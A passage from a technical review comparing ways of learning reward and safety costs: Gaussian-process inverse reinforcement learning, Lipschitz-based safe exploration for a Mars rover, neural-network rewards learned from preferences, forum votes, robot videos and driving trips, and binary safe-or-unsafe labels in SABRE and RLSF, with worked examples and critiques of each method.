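In one test, the demonstrator drove as fast as possible on a simulated highway, but kept to at most twice the other cars' speed when police were less than two car lengths away. This is the gravel problem again, because high speed is good or bad depending on whether police are nearby. The Gaussian process recovered this rule from human demonstrations more accurately than the linear methods did. In another test, on a grid of 1,024 cells containing coloured objects, 16 demonstrations of eight steps each were enough to learn a reward that worked as well as the true one. Levine and colleagues admit that they chose tests on which weighted sums would struggle. They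 expect a linear method to do about as well where good features are already known.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, compared the two classes more directly. They gave a simulated robot arm a reward with one peak surrounded by four pits. With only the position of the arm's tip as input, the Gaussian process could learn this reward and the weighted sum could not. They also tried using 25 overlapping bumps as features, spread evenly over the area, which can be added up to reproduce the peak and the pits. With these features, in a simpler navigation task with the same kind of reward, the weighted sum needed fewer examples than the Gaussian process. So an engineer should use the right features if they are known, and assume only smoothness otherwise.

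Levine and Koltun also used the Gaussian process to learn three driving styles from 13-second examples of human driving, either sixteen in all or sixteen per style (their description is ambiguous). For the aggressive and evasive styles, the average speed of the learned driving was within 1 km/h of the average in new human examples. The learned tailgater was slower than the human, at 97.5 km/h against 115.3, and spent no time just in front of another car, while the human spent seven seconds there.

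Demonstrations can also be turned into comparisons. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) treat each observed action as preferred to every other action available in that state, then fit a Gaussian process with the same Φ formula that Biyik and colleagues use. They tested this only on small numerical problems.

### Declaring a state safe before visiting it

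Predicting preferences is one use of smoothness. Safety engineers rely on it more heavily, to decide whether a machine may enter a state that it has never visited. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, consider a rover on Mars that could damage itself on a steep slope. Each state has an unknown safety value, which is a cost with the sign reversed and has to stay above a threshold h. The program certifies a new state s if it can find a state s′, already known to be safe, for which

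l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is the lowest safety value at s′ consistent with the measurements, d is the distance between the two states, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the most the safety value can change per unit of distance.

Suppose the safety value at the rover's position is 5, the threshold is 2 and the constant is 1.5 per metre. The value is 3 above the threshold and can fall by at most 1.5 per metre, so every state within 2 metres is safe, even those the rover has never visited. If the measurement is noisy and the true value could be as low as 4.4, the certified distance shrinks to 1.6 metres.

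The rover moves to a certified state, takes another measurement and certifies more states. Turchetta and colleagues also require safe routes into and back from each state, because the floor of a crater may be flat but impossible to leave. They prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

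They simulated this on a 120 by 70 metre area of real Martian terrain. The rover attempted no unsafe moves and explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach. Unlike the theorem, the simulation decided what was safe using only the Gaussian process, without the Lipschitz rule, and its error margins were only 1.4 standard deviations on each side. A normal variable falls more than 1.4 standard deviations below its mean about 8% of the time, so the result is better evidence for the general approach than for the guarantee.

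*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a reward. The machine first expands its certified region, then looks for the best policy inside it. It can stop expanding once the best plan stays within that region even under optimistic assumptions about the ground outside, so a rover sent to collect one rock sample doesn't need to map the whole plain.

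The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a small onboard computer. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace it with a weighted average of nearby measurements. They assume that the Lipschitz constant is known, and their safety proof then takes one line. If g is the true safety value,

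g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

The first inequality is the Lipschitz assumption, the next holds if the measurement bounds are correct, and the last is the rule for certifying a state.

On Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues' program finished exploring in 0.79 seconds and entered no unsafe states, while Wachi and Sui's method took 10.73 seconds and entered one. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states, compared with 674 for Wachi and Sui's method. The 1,979 figure is hard to interpret because they describe the terrain as a 40 by 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells.

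### A cliff inside the certified distance

If there were a cliff 1.2 metres from the rover in the worked example, the safety value would stay near 5 up to the edge and then drop to −10. At 1.5 metres, the rule would give a value of at least 5 − 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.75 and certify the state as safe, so the rover would drive over the edge. The rule fails because the safety value isn't Lipschitz with a constant of 1.5, even though the measurement and arithmetic are correct.

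More measurements at the rover's position don't help, because they are the same with or without a cliff. A larger constant doesn't help much either. If the drop of about 15 happens over one centimetre, the constant has to be about 1,500 per metre, and a margin of 3 certifies only 2 millimetres of ground. For a perfectly vertical drop, no finite constant is large enough.

The Gaussian process has the same problem, though less visibly, because with a fixed kernel its uncertainty estimate is no higher where the cost changes abruptly than where it is flat.

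In driving, the reward can change abruptly between nearly identical situations. A wheel 5 centimetres inside the kerb is close by distance to a wheel 5 centimetres over it, and crossing a stop line just before the light turns red is close to crossing it just after. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that features with sudden jumps suit their method poorly. Levine and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a kernel that stretches distances around one value of a feature so that the reward can change quickly there. The program learns that value from demonstrations, so this works only if the demonstrations show where the jump is.

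An engineer can also choose a quantity that changes gradually. Turchetta and colleagues have the rover measure the height of the ground, and they set the limit at a slope of 25 degrees although the rover can climb 30. A safe/unsafe label would change abruptly at the angle where the rover tips over, but the slope usually changes over several metres. For a car, the distance to the kerb is a better choice than whether the car has hit it. Choosing such a quantity removes the jumps that a label creates, but not those that exist in the environment, such as a sheer drop.

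### What the guarantees cost

All of these safety methods need numerical measurements of the safety value. A rover can get them from its sensors, but a person comparing two overtakes reveals only which is worse, not how far either is from the threshold. A person could rate the danger of each overtake instead, but Biyik and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people find it hard to put numbers on behaviour.

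The machine also needs a safe place to start. Wachi and Sui point out that without one, it has no safe first action. This requirement is often easy to meet, since Turchetta and colleagues require only one safe state in which the machine can remain, such as a car being parked.

The number of measurements needed is a bigger obstacle. With the settings that Murali and colleagues used on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, their formula bounds the error of an estimate at 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. The bound never falls below 0.08, because averaging over neighbouring cells blurs the differences between them. They acknowledge that their method saves computing time but needs more measurements. That trade suits a rover, but not a system that has to ask a person for each measurement.

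Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, extend safe exploration to vehicles that move continuously, and limit the number of measurements n by

n / (βₙγₙ) ≤ C / ε²

where ε is the error they accept, C depends on the noise, βₙ sets the width of the error margins, and γₙ is the most that n measurements can reveal about the function. Halving the error therefore raises the limit to at least four times as many measurements. A rougher function has a larger γₙ, which raises it further.

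Extra features increase the number of measurements even more. Suppose each feature has a range of 20 units and each measurement certifies everything within a distance of 2. Covering the whole range takes at least 5 measurements with one feature, 25 with two and 625 with four. With 22 features, as in the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' cost, it takes at least 2.4 × 10¹⁵. By comparison, a weighted sum of 22 features has only 22 unknowns. Learned feature weights can reduce the number of measurements if most of the features are irrelevant, but the program first has to find out which ones matter. The mini-golf robot needed only 15 questions partly because it had only two features.

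### The need for some regularity

Defenders of smoothness reply that a machine needs some such assumption. Turchetta and colleagues say it is impossible to guarantee that every visited state is safe without prior knowledge of the safety value, for example when that value is discontinuous. Prajapat and colleagues likewise need a measurement at one point to give information about nearby points. For the same reason, a car could never safely leave the cells it started in if each cell could have any cost, regardless of its neighbors' costs.

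This is a good argument, and it also weakens the objection about cliffs when that objection comes from someone who prefers weighted sums. A weighted sum is Lipschitz in its features, with a constant that depends on the size of the weights, and it must also be linear, so anyone who trusts one already assumes more than smoothness. Engineers who use neural networks often add a smoothness penalty during training.

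However, the need for some constant doesn't justify choosing 1.5. Murali and colleagues consider the Lipschitz constant more intuitive to estimate from data than the smoothness measure used in earlier guarantees. But a cautious rover collects data only on ground it has already certified as safe, and the steepest slope it has measured there is very weak evidence about a cliff it has never approached.

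## The case for neural networks with no assumed form

A weighted sum and a Gaussian process both need someone to supply the features, and for many tasks nobody can. A gymnast recognises a good backflip at once but would struggle to list the angles and speeds that make it good. The quality of an answer to a question is even harder to reduce to measurements.

Supporters of neural networks therefore drop the list. A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear step, and with enough units it can approximate any continuous function. It can take in joint positions, pixels or text and form its own features during training. Because neural networks can fit so many different functions, we should expect them to need many labels. Supporters therefore also look for labels that take almost no extra work to collect, such as votes on a web forum, recordings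 that robots have already made, or the routes that people drive anyway.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained a network on a few dozen demonstrations. They kept the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, in which a path's probability is exp(−c) / Z and Z adds up exp(−c) over every possible path, but a network now supplies the cost c. Training minimises

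(average cost of the demonstrations) + log Z

The first term alone would favour a cost that is low everywhere. The second term prevents this, because lowering the cost of a path that nobody demonstrated makes Z larger. The network therefore has to assign the demonstrations a lower cost than the alternatives.

Ziebart and colleagues could calculate Z exactly on a road map, but a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. Finn and colleagues estimate it from M sampled paths:

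Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Here q(τⱼ) is the probability that the robot produces path τⱼ, and dividing by it stops common paths from counting too much. The estimate is poor if the samples miss the low-cost paths, which contribute most to Z. The program can't yet identify these paths because it is still learning the cost, so it improves the cost and the sampling together. After the robot tries a few movements, the program updates the cost, then adjusts the robot's controller slightly towards lower cost before the next few movements. The samples gradually shift towards the low-cost paths.

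The researchers tested this on a real robot arm. For placing a plate in a dish rack, they first wrote a cost by hand, and the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. With the learned cost, it succeeded every time. To teach the robot to pour almonds from one cup into another, they guided the arm through 30 demonstrations. It got an average of 84.7% of the almonds into the target cup with the learned neural network cost, and none with an affine cost, a simpler version without the network's hidden layers.

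The shape of the affine cost probably explains this. It is the squared length of a weighted sum of the inputs, so its value halfway between two situations is never more than the average of its values at those two. If holding the cup upright far from the target and tipping it over the target both have a low cost, then half-tipping it midway between them must also have a low cost, even though this spills the almonds onto the table. A network can give the midway situation a high cost while keeping the cost of the other two low.

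This is good evidence that some tasks need more than a simple function of raw measurements, although it comes from one task with at most two cup positions. A flexible network was not enough on its own, since an older method that used the same kind of network but didn't adapt its samples got only 10% of the almonds into the cup.

The learned pouring cost was also hard to reuse. When the robot used it, without further updates, to learn to pour at new cup positions, the share of almonds in the cup fell to 34%. Finn and colleagues note that the cost can be discarded and the controller kept. That is fine for pouring almonds, but an engineer who wants to use the learned cost as a safety limit on other behaviour has to keep it.

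### Smoothness returns as a penalty

In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole, the network had about 16,000 parameters and the program had 20 demonstrations. A huge number of different costs would fit those demonstrations, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties, called regularisers, to steer training towards some of them. The first is

Σ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²

where cₜ is the cost at moment t of a trajectory. It penalises changes in the cost's rate of change. If the cost at three successive moments is 5, 4 and 3, the penalty is zero. If it is 5, 4 and 4.5, the rate goes from −1 to +0.5 and the penalty is 1.5², or 2.25.

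This penalty brings back a form of smoothness. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the cost can change with distance, while the penalty discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls over time. The effect is much the same because the robot takes 20 steps a second, so successive situations are usually very similar. A cost that jumps when a cup starts to spill would incur a large penalty. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that sharp changes are sometimes better, but slowly changing costs were good enough for all of their tasks.

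The second penalty is meant to make the cost fall steadily during a demonstration:

Σ max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)²

(As printed, the formula allows a rise of up to 1 per step.) It assumes that a demonstration makes steady progress towards a goal. That suits pouring almonds, but it would be a poor fit for the danger of a car trip, which rises and falls throughout.

In simulation, the first penalty improved the results in all four settings, and without it the robot couldn't get the peg into the hole. The second penalty helped in three of the four.

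### Learning from short clips

Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. A network gives each moment a reward, the program adds up the rewards in each clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the two totals into a probability that the person prefers clip 1. Training minimises

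loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

If the person picks clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they call the clips equally good, μ₁ and μ₂ are both 0.5. A comparison adds 0.22 to the loss if the network assigned the chosen clip a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if that probability was 20%.

Meanwhile, a second network learns to act in ways that earn the predicted reward, and its behaviour supplies new clips. The program trains three reward networks on different random samples of the answers so far, and shows the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

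With 700 human answers per task, the method came close to ordinary training with the true reward on most of eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, it used 5,500 answers per game and learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. People took three to five seconds per answer, so each task took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. The backflip took 900 answers and less than an hour. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost an estimated $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

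These results show how many labels are needed more clearly than they show that a network is needed. The true rewards in the robot tasks were linear or quadratic functions of quantities such as position and speed, so a weighted sum of the right features could have represented them. The Atari games and the backflip are better evidence for the network because nobody supplied features for them. However, the researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves and judged the result from video.

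The timing of the comparisons also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips showed only poor play, so the network's reward estimates for anything better were guesses. Because the network can represent almost any cost, it can make almost any error in situations that nobody has judged, so people have to keep giving feedback as the behaviour changes.

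### Votes that people have already cast

An hour of human feedback per task is practical for one robot skill, but a reward for written answers has to cover every subject people ask about, which would take far more labels than a company could easily buy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, instead used votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as better, which gave them about 15 million comparisons without collecting any new labels.

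They started from language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, replaced each model's last layer with one that outputs a single score, and trained the models with the Bradley–Terry loss. Then they measured whether more votes improved the models' results on three kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot planted errors, or polished answers that miss the question | Loss falls steadily at every model size |
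| Objective | Pick the correct answer in maths, coding or general knowledge | Loss falls on all tests for the largest model and on none for the smallest |
| Subjective | Predict which answer a person or another AI system preferred | No lasting improvement at any size |

Style partly explains the last row. Early in training, the model mostly favoured longer answers. It was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data it relied less on length, which helped on StackExchange but hurt on tests whose judges like long answers. After Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for style, the largest model generally did better than the medium one, but more votes still didn't help. They leave the reason open, but forum voters and the judges in these tests probably want different things. If so, more votes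 wouldn't teach the model what the judges want.

The forum votes were most useful as preparation for a smaller set of purpose-made labels. The researchers trained the 72-billion-parameter model further on three sets of comparisons. On a test of picking the correct program from two, forum training raised accuracy from 70.5% to 78.8% when about 7,000 comparisons followed it, but only from 82.3% to 82.4% when 800,000 did. Forum training followed by the 7,000 comparisons also did better than 100,000 comparisons without it, which reached 75.0%, although the two sets differ in more than size.

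The gains on safety tests were much smaller. On one harmlessness test, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 70.3% with the smallest set and fell from 60.5% to 60.0% with the largest. StackExchange users vote on whether an answer solves a problem, so it isn't surprising that their votes contain little information about harm.

### Labels from robot recordings

Robots have no equivalent of forum votes, but laboratories have made huge numbers of recordings. For *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people doing tasks by hand. They trained a vision-language model to estimate from a video how far the task has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot can use this estimate as its reward.

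In a successful recording, the label for each frame is just the elapsed time divided by the total time, so a frame 15 seconds into a one-minute recording gets 0.25. This makes no sense for a failed attempt, so Liang and colleagues also train the model to say which of two videos does the task better. They construct the pairs without new human labels, in three ways:

- a successful attempt beats a failed attempt at the same task
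- a video of the requested task beats a video of some other task
- a video played forwards beats the same video partly rewound, which looks like a robot undoing its work

In a test, the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, from laboratories whose recordings weren't in its training data. The score is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many are wrong as right. Training on elapsed time alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons that didn't involve failed attempts raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts as well raised it to 0.64. With the learned reward, a real robot's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice.

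Elapsed time is still a doubtful label for progress. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event2Reward* that a robot may stall or lose progress while a model trained on time may keep predicting that progress is rising. The robot then earns a reward for the action that set it back. Comparing whole videos doesn't fix this, because it doesn't show when things went wrong.

Nie and colleagues instead mark events within a recording. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, nobody can say exactly how much progress the drop cost, but the moment after it is clearly worse than both the moment before and the moment of recovery. For such an event, the model incurs the penalty

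max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

where p is the predicted progress while the cup is on the table, p_before and p_after are the predictions before the drop and after the recovery, and m is a margin. Suppose the predictions before and after are 0.60 and 0.65 and the margin is 0.1. The prediction for the dropped cup should then be at most 0.50. If it is 0.70, the penalty is 0.2², or 0.04.

These relations don't work without the time labels. A model that continued its training on relations alone satisfied more of them than any other version, but its predictions varied by only 0.0021 within a recording, which is far too little to guide a robot. With both kinds of label, robots in four simulated tasks had an average success rate of 36.7% over the course of training, compared with 19.6% for time labels alone. Adding comparisons of whole videos to the time labels didn't improve the rate,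 which was 19.4%. In contrast, *ROBOMETER* found that such comparisons helped, but most of its tests measured how well a model ranks finished attempts, and a model can do that well without detecting the moment when a cup falls.

Each method had 30 minutes of training per task on real robots. Average success on three precise insertion tasks was 60.0% with Nie and colleagues' reward and 37.8% with *ROBOMETER*'s. On three easier tasks, it was 90.0% and 81.7%. Each method had only three training runs per task, so the larger difference is more convincing.

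For a new task, a person marks events in five imperfect recordings, which takes about a minute. But the model had already learned from a much larger set of marked recordings. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, marked the events first, and then people independently annotated each of the 72,592 recordings that the researchers kept. In the part of the data for which the researchers report agreement rates, GPT-5.6 Sol and the people chose the same main category 87.6% of the time. So the method needs a lot of human labelling, but people do most of it once, and many later tasks benefit from it.

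### Driving directions from ordinary trips

Some demonstrations come from people's ordinary use of a product. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned a reward for routes from 110 million trips that people navigated with the app. The road network has about 200 million states, so calculating Z over all possible routes even once takes a great deal of computation. Their method includes all the alternatives for the next few steps, as Ziebart and colleagues did, and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that. Looking ten steps ahead gave the most accurate routes and cut training time considerably.

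The study compared several classes of reward on the same trips in nine metropolitan areas, so it is a rare direct test of how a reward's expressiveness affects predictions of human behaviour. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the driver's whole route.

| Reward | Parameters in the worldwide version | Driving routes matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
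| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on the same features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Separate value for every link in the network | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate values | 360 million | 50.3% |

The neural network improved on the weighted sum by less than one percentage point, while the separate values, which are the arbitrary table from the start of this report, improved on it by almost four. The network gained less because its only inputs are features such as travel time, distance, surface and speed limit, and it can't respond to something that no feature records. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives the example of a road in Nottingham that the map data marked as private because it has a gate. The gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly go through it, but the app sent them on a long detour. If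 the road had its own value, the program could learn that drivers can use it.

Learning such a table is practical only because the driving trips provide labels without extra human effort. An average trip crosses about 100 road segments, so 110 million trips provide an average of roughly 30 observations for each of the 360 million values, though busy roads get many more and quiet ones get few or none. Each value applies to one place, so it can't be used to estimate values for a new road or another city.

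Worldwide, the full model matched about 16% more driving routes than the hand-tuned penalties did. It is less certain that the model learned what drivers want. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that it will pick up some rewards that don't reflect people's true preferences. The trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so presumably many of them followed the app's suggestion. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a flexible reward can absorb this kind of selection, along with measurement errors and routes unavailable at the time. It may then predict today's trips well but wrongly forecast what drivers would do if a road closed or a toll went up. A less flexible reward can make the same mistake, but it has fewer ways to absorb these effects.

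*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have applied similar methods to other everyday records, to study taxi trips and why readers continue or abandon a serialised story. It also describes how to regain some of the clarity of a weighted sum by training a simple choice model to imitate the network and then reading the preferences off the simple model.

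### Assumptions inside the network

All of these methods still make assumptions about the cost, some of them through the network's design. Christiano and colleagues add up a separate reward for each moment of a clip, and in the Atari games each reward depends on only the last four frames. Their network therefore can't represent a preference about something that happened ten seconds earlier, however many comparisons people make. Finn and colleagues set the network's initial weights so that it passes its input through unchanged. Training then starts from a bowl-shaped cost, much like the affine one that failed at pouring, and changes it only as much as the demonstrations require. They chose this starting point because they generally prefer simpler costs, and they found that it helped the cost generalise.

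Other assumptions come from the starting point and the penalties used in training. Barnes and colleagues started their weighted sum and their network within 2% of the hand-tuned penalties, so both began with the engineers' opinions about U-turns and unpaved roads. The separate values started at zero, and training penalised moving them away from it. Christiano and colleagues also penalised large weights, and adjusted that penalty to stop the network from fitting its training answers too closely.

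Pretraining, the general training a model gets before it is trained on any preferences, probably matters most. In 2016, Finn and colleagues tried to learn a cost directly from camera images and failed, because too many costs fitted the demonstrations. Ten years later, *ROBOMETER* learns rewards from video, starting from a model already trained on a vast number of images and texts. When Liang and colleagues replaced that model with a smaller network that had a different design and no such pretraining, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.01, even with the same million recordings. We can't attribute the whole drop to pretraining, because size and design changed too, but a million recordings weren't enough for the smaller network.

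Supporters can fairly reply that assumptions drawn from millions of images are probably better than a quickly written list of features, and the robot results support this. But these assumptions are much harder to check. An engineer who assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1.5 can work out exactly what kind of cliff would violate it, whereas nobody can do the same for a vision-language model. RoboReward, an earlier reward model, started from the same pretrained model as *ROBOMETER*, but when Liang and colleagues used it to train a real robot, it often gave the highest reward for picking up the wrong object.

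## The case for safe-or-unsafe labels over long stretches of behaviour

Chirra and colleagues ask people whether a stretch of driving was safe or unsafe, which is a simpler question than which of two overtakes is more dangerous. They use a neural network to learn the cost, without assuming that it is a weighted sum or that it is smooth. To save people effort, one answer can cover a whole trajectory, and people see only trajectories that contain something new. Chirra and colleagues chose yes-or-no answers because they consider them more intuitive than numbers, and they cite evidence that people are less consistent when they give numbers.

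The drawback is that each label carries at most one bit of information about a stretch that may last 1,000 steps. The program has to work out which steps made the stretch unsafe, a problem known as credit assignment. Labels for single steps avoid this problem but have a different weakness.

### Binary labels and noisy numbers

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, consider a robot vacuum cleaner that shouldn't fall down the stairs, roll over cables or suck up its owner's possessions. Between cleaning sessions, the owner labels actions as safe or unsafe. The program learns less from these labels than it would from measurements, even when the safety function is linear.

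Suppose the only feature is the distance to the stairs, and driving forward is safe beyond some unknown cut-off. The owner has marked 10, 15 and 20 centimetres as unsafe, and 60, 65 and 70 as safe. The cut-off could be anywhere between 20 and 60 centimetres, so every distance in that range is still in doubt. Bennett and colleagues call this range the region of disagreement. More labels at 10 or 70 centimetres wouldn't shrink it.

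Suppose a sensor measures a safety value that rises linearly with distance and is positive where driving forward is safe. It reads −2.4 at 15 centimetres and 2.7 at 65 centimetres, so the line through these points crosses zero at about 38.5 centimetres. The readings are noisy, so the true cut-off may be a little to either side, but more readings at the same two distances would narrow it down. Numbers far from the cut-off show the slope of the line, while binary labels show only which side of the cut-off a point is on. In Bennett and colleagues' illustration, the region of disagreement is far smaller with numbers than with labels, even though only the numbers contain errors.

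### Going where safety is in doubt

To learn from binary labels, the robot therefore has to reach the states that are still in doubt, without doing anything unsafe on the way. Bennett and colleagues' algorithm, SABRE, starts with a class of possible safety functions and one policy that everyone knows to be safe, such as standing still. It then repeats these steps:

1. Keep every function in the class that agrees with all the labels so far.
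2. Allow only policies whose actions are safe according to every remaining function.
3. Among these policies, train one to visit states where the remaining functions disagree.
4. Have the owner label the doubtful actions in the states that the robot saw.

When the robot can reach few states whose safety is uncertain, SABRE trains it for its actual task, still using only policies known to be safe. The owner can approve an action the robot has never tried, so the robot doesn't need a Lipschitz certificate like the Mars rover's to try it.

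The third step matters because a robot that pursued its task and asked whenever it was unsure might spend its time where there is little to learn. Bennett and colleagues built a small simulation with one high-reward path, where the robot learns about safety slowly, and one low-reward path, where it learns quickly. SABRE took the low-reward path first. Within 7,000 episodes it found a nearly optimal policy, with no unsafe actions and labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The true safety function was a weighted sum of features given to the robot, so the test provides little evidence about more complicated safety functions.

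The theory behind SABRE needs a class with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The cut-off on the distance to the stairs can label any single point as safe or unsafe. With two points, it can't label the nearer one safe and the farther one unsafe, so its VC dimension is 1. A weighted sum of three features with an adjustable cut-off has a VC dimension of 4. The table with 4,000 cells has a VC dimension of 4,000, because it allows every combination of labels. A class that contains every function on infinitely many states has an infinite VC dimension, so the theorem gives no limit on the number of labels.

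If the dimension is finite, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to it. Greater accuracy requires few extra labels. Reducing the acceptable shortfall in reward from 10% to 1% takes at least ten times as many episodes but only about twice as many labels.

SABRE is certain to be safe during training, not just highly likely to be, as long as the true safety function is in the class of candidate functions and every label is correct. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition is a major limitation. SABRE also has to check whether any two remaining candidates disagree about a state, which is routine for weighted sums but much harder for neural networks. According to Chirra and colleagues, nobody had adapted the algorithm to complex environments.

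### One label for a whole segment

Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback or RLSF, gives up these guarantees and uses a neural network. A segment counts as safe only if all its steps are. If the network thinks step *t* is safe with probability pₜ, then

P(segment safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Training the network to make the evaluator's labels as probable as possible fails for long segments, because the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. If the untrained network gives every step a 50% chance of being safe, the product for 500 steps is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Even at 99% per step, it is only 0.7%. The network therefore rates every long segment as almost certainly unsafe. If the evaluator agrees, the correction is close to zero and the network doesn't learn which step was at fault, whereas a label of safe can produce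 an enormous correction. Chirra and colleagues tried this method and found that the corrections quickly vanished or exploded.

For an unsafe segment, the correct probability is 1 − p₁p₂…pₖ, the chance that at least one step is unsafe. They replace it with (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), the chance that every step is unsafe. Usually only some of the steps in an unsafe segment are unsafe, but the logarithm of this product splits into a separate term for each step. Training then becomes ordinary classification. The program copies the segment's label to every step in it, and the network learns to predict that label from the step.

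Chirra and colleagues prove that the new loss is never lower than the original one, so reducing it also limits the original. The new loss can still be much higher than the original. For example, the network might consider the two steps of an unsafe segment safe with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The original loss uses the chance that at least one step is unsafe, which is 82%, and comes to 0.20. The new loss uses the chance that both are unsafe, which is 8%, and comes to 2.53.

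### Safe steps with unsafe labels

With enough data, the classifier's estimate for each step approaches the share of its appearances that were in safe segments. An unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is zero. A safe step can appear in both safe and unsafe segments. Suppose the car passes a junction safely on five trips, but three of those trips go wrong somewhere else. The estimate for the junction is 2/5, or 0.4. Since this is below one half, the program treats the junction as unsafe.

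The learned cost can be too high but never too low, so a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost. But the proof of this assumes that every state has received feedback, that every label is correct and that the program has the exact shares. If the evaluator overlooks a hazard in most of the segments where it appears, the program will treat the hazard as safe.

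More data from the same policy doesn't change the share of safe labels each state receives, although Chirra and colleagues expect more data to reduce the bias. Every trip includes the car's parking space. If 60% of trips contain an unsafe moment and the evaluator gives one label per trip, the estimate for the parking space settles at 0.4, and the program treats the space as unsafe however many trips are labelled. The estimate rises only when the policy improves. Chirra and colleagues could not use long segments in their driving tasks because the untrained car drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe.

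The policy can also preserve the program's mistakes. If the program overestimates the cost of a place, the car avoids it and never collects the feedback that would correct the error. Underestimates get corrected because the car keeps visiting those places. Discarding old feedback made the learned policies noticeably more conservative. In one task, raising the threshold to compensate for the bias improved the results, but the size of the bias isn't known in advance, and raising the threshold by more than the bias removes the guarantee.

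*SafeMIL* (2025) faces the same difficulty with rejected trajectories, because a short piece of one may be harmless. It therefore compares bags of pieces, and assumes only that a bag from rejected trajectories has a higher average cost than a bag from unlabelled ones. This is likely to be true if the bags are large enough, even when some rejected pieces are harmless. *OSIL* (2026) learns from the same kind of data, but trains its cost model to give a rejected trajectory a higher total cost than an unlabelled one.

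### Showing people only what is new

RLSF records which states the evaluator has already seen. It converts each state into a short code based on which side of each of several random planes the state lies on, so similar states usually have the same code. The evaluator sees a trajectory only if enough of its states have new codes. Queries become rarer during training because the policy visits fewer new states.

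In one comparison, this rule generated about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than every alternative, each of which had a budget of 2,000 queries. The alternatives chose trajectories at random or by how unsure the network was, and spread the queries evenly over training or concentrated them at the start.

The codes bring back a weak form of smoothness, since a state counts as familiar if a similar one has already occurred. The network also generalises labels to similar states. So Chirra and colleagues drop the Lipschitz constant and the guarantees that depend on it, but still rely on similar situations usually having similar costs.

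### Where whole-trajectory labels were enough

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios. On the robot tasks, they compared its average return with the best run of a standard method that is given the true cost. RLSF reached roughly 80% of that return or more on seven of the 11 tasks. It did worst when a robot had to push a block past obstacles, with about half the return. In the driving scenarios, it was about as safe as the method that is given the true cost.

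The number of queries understates the amount of labelling, because each query shows the evaluator one trajectory, and the evaluator may have to label every step of it.

| Tasks | Steps per label | Trajectories shown per task | Labels per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a boundary or below a speed (7 tasks) | 500 or 1,000 | 647 to 4,170 | 647 to 4,170 |
| Avoid obstacles (4 tasks) | 1 | 3,368 to 7,892 | 3.4 to 7.9 million |
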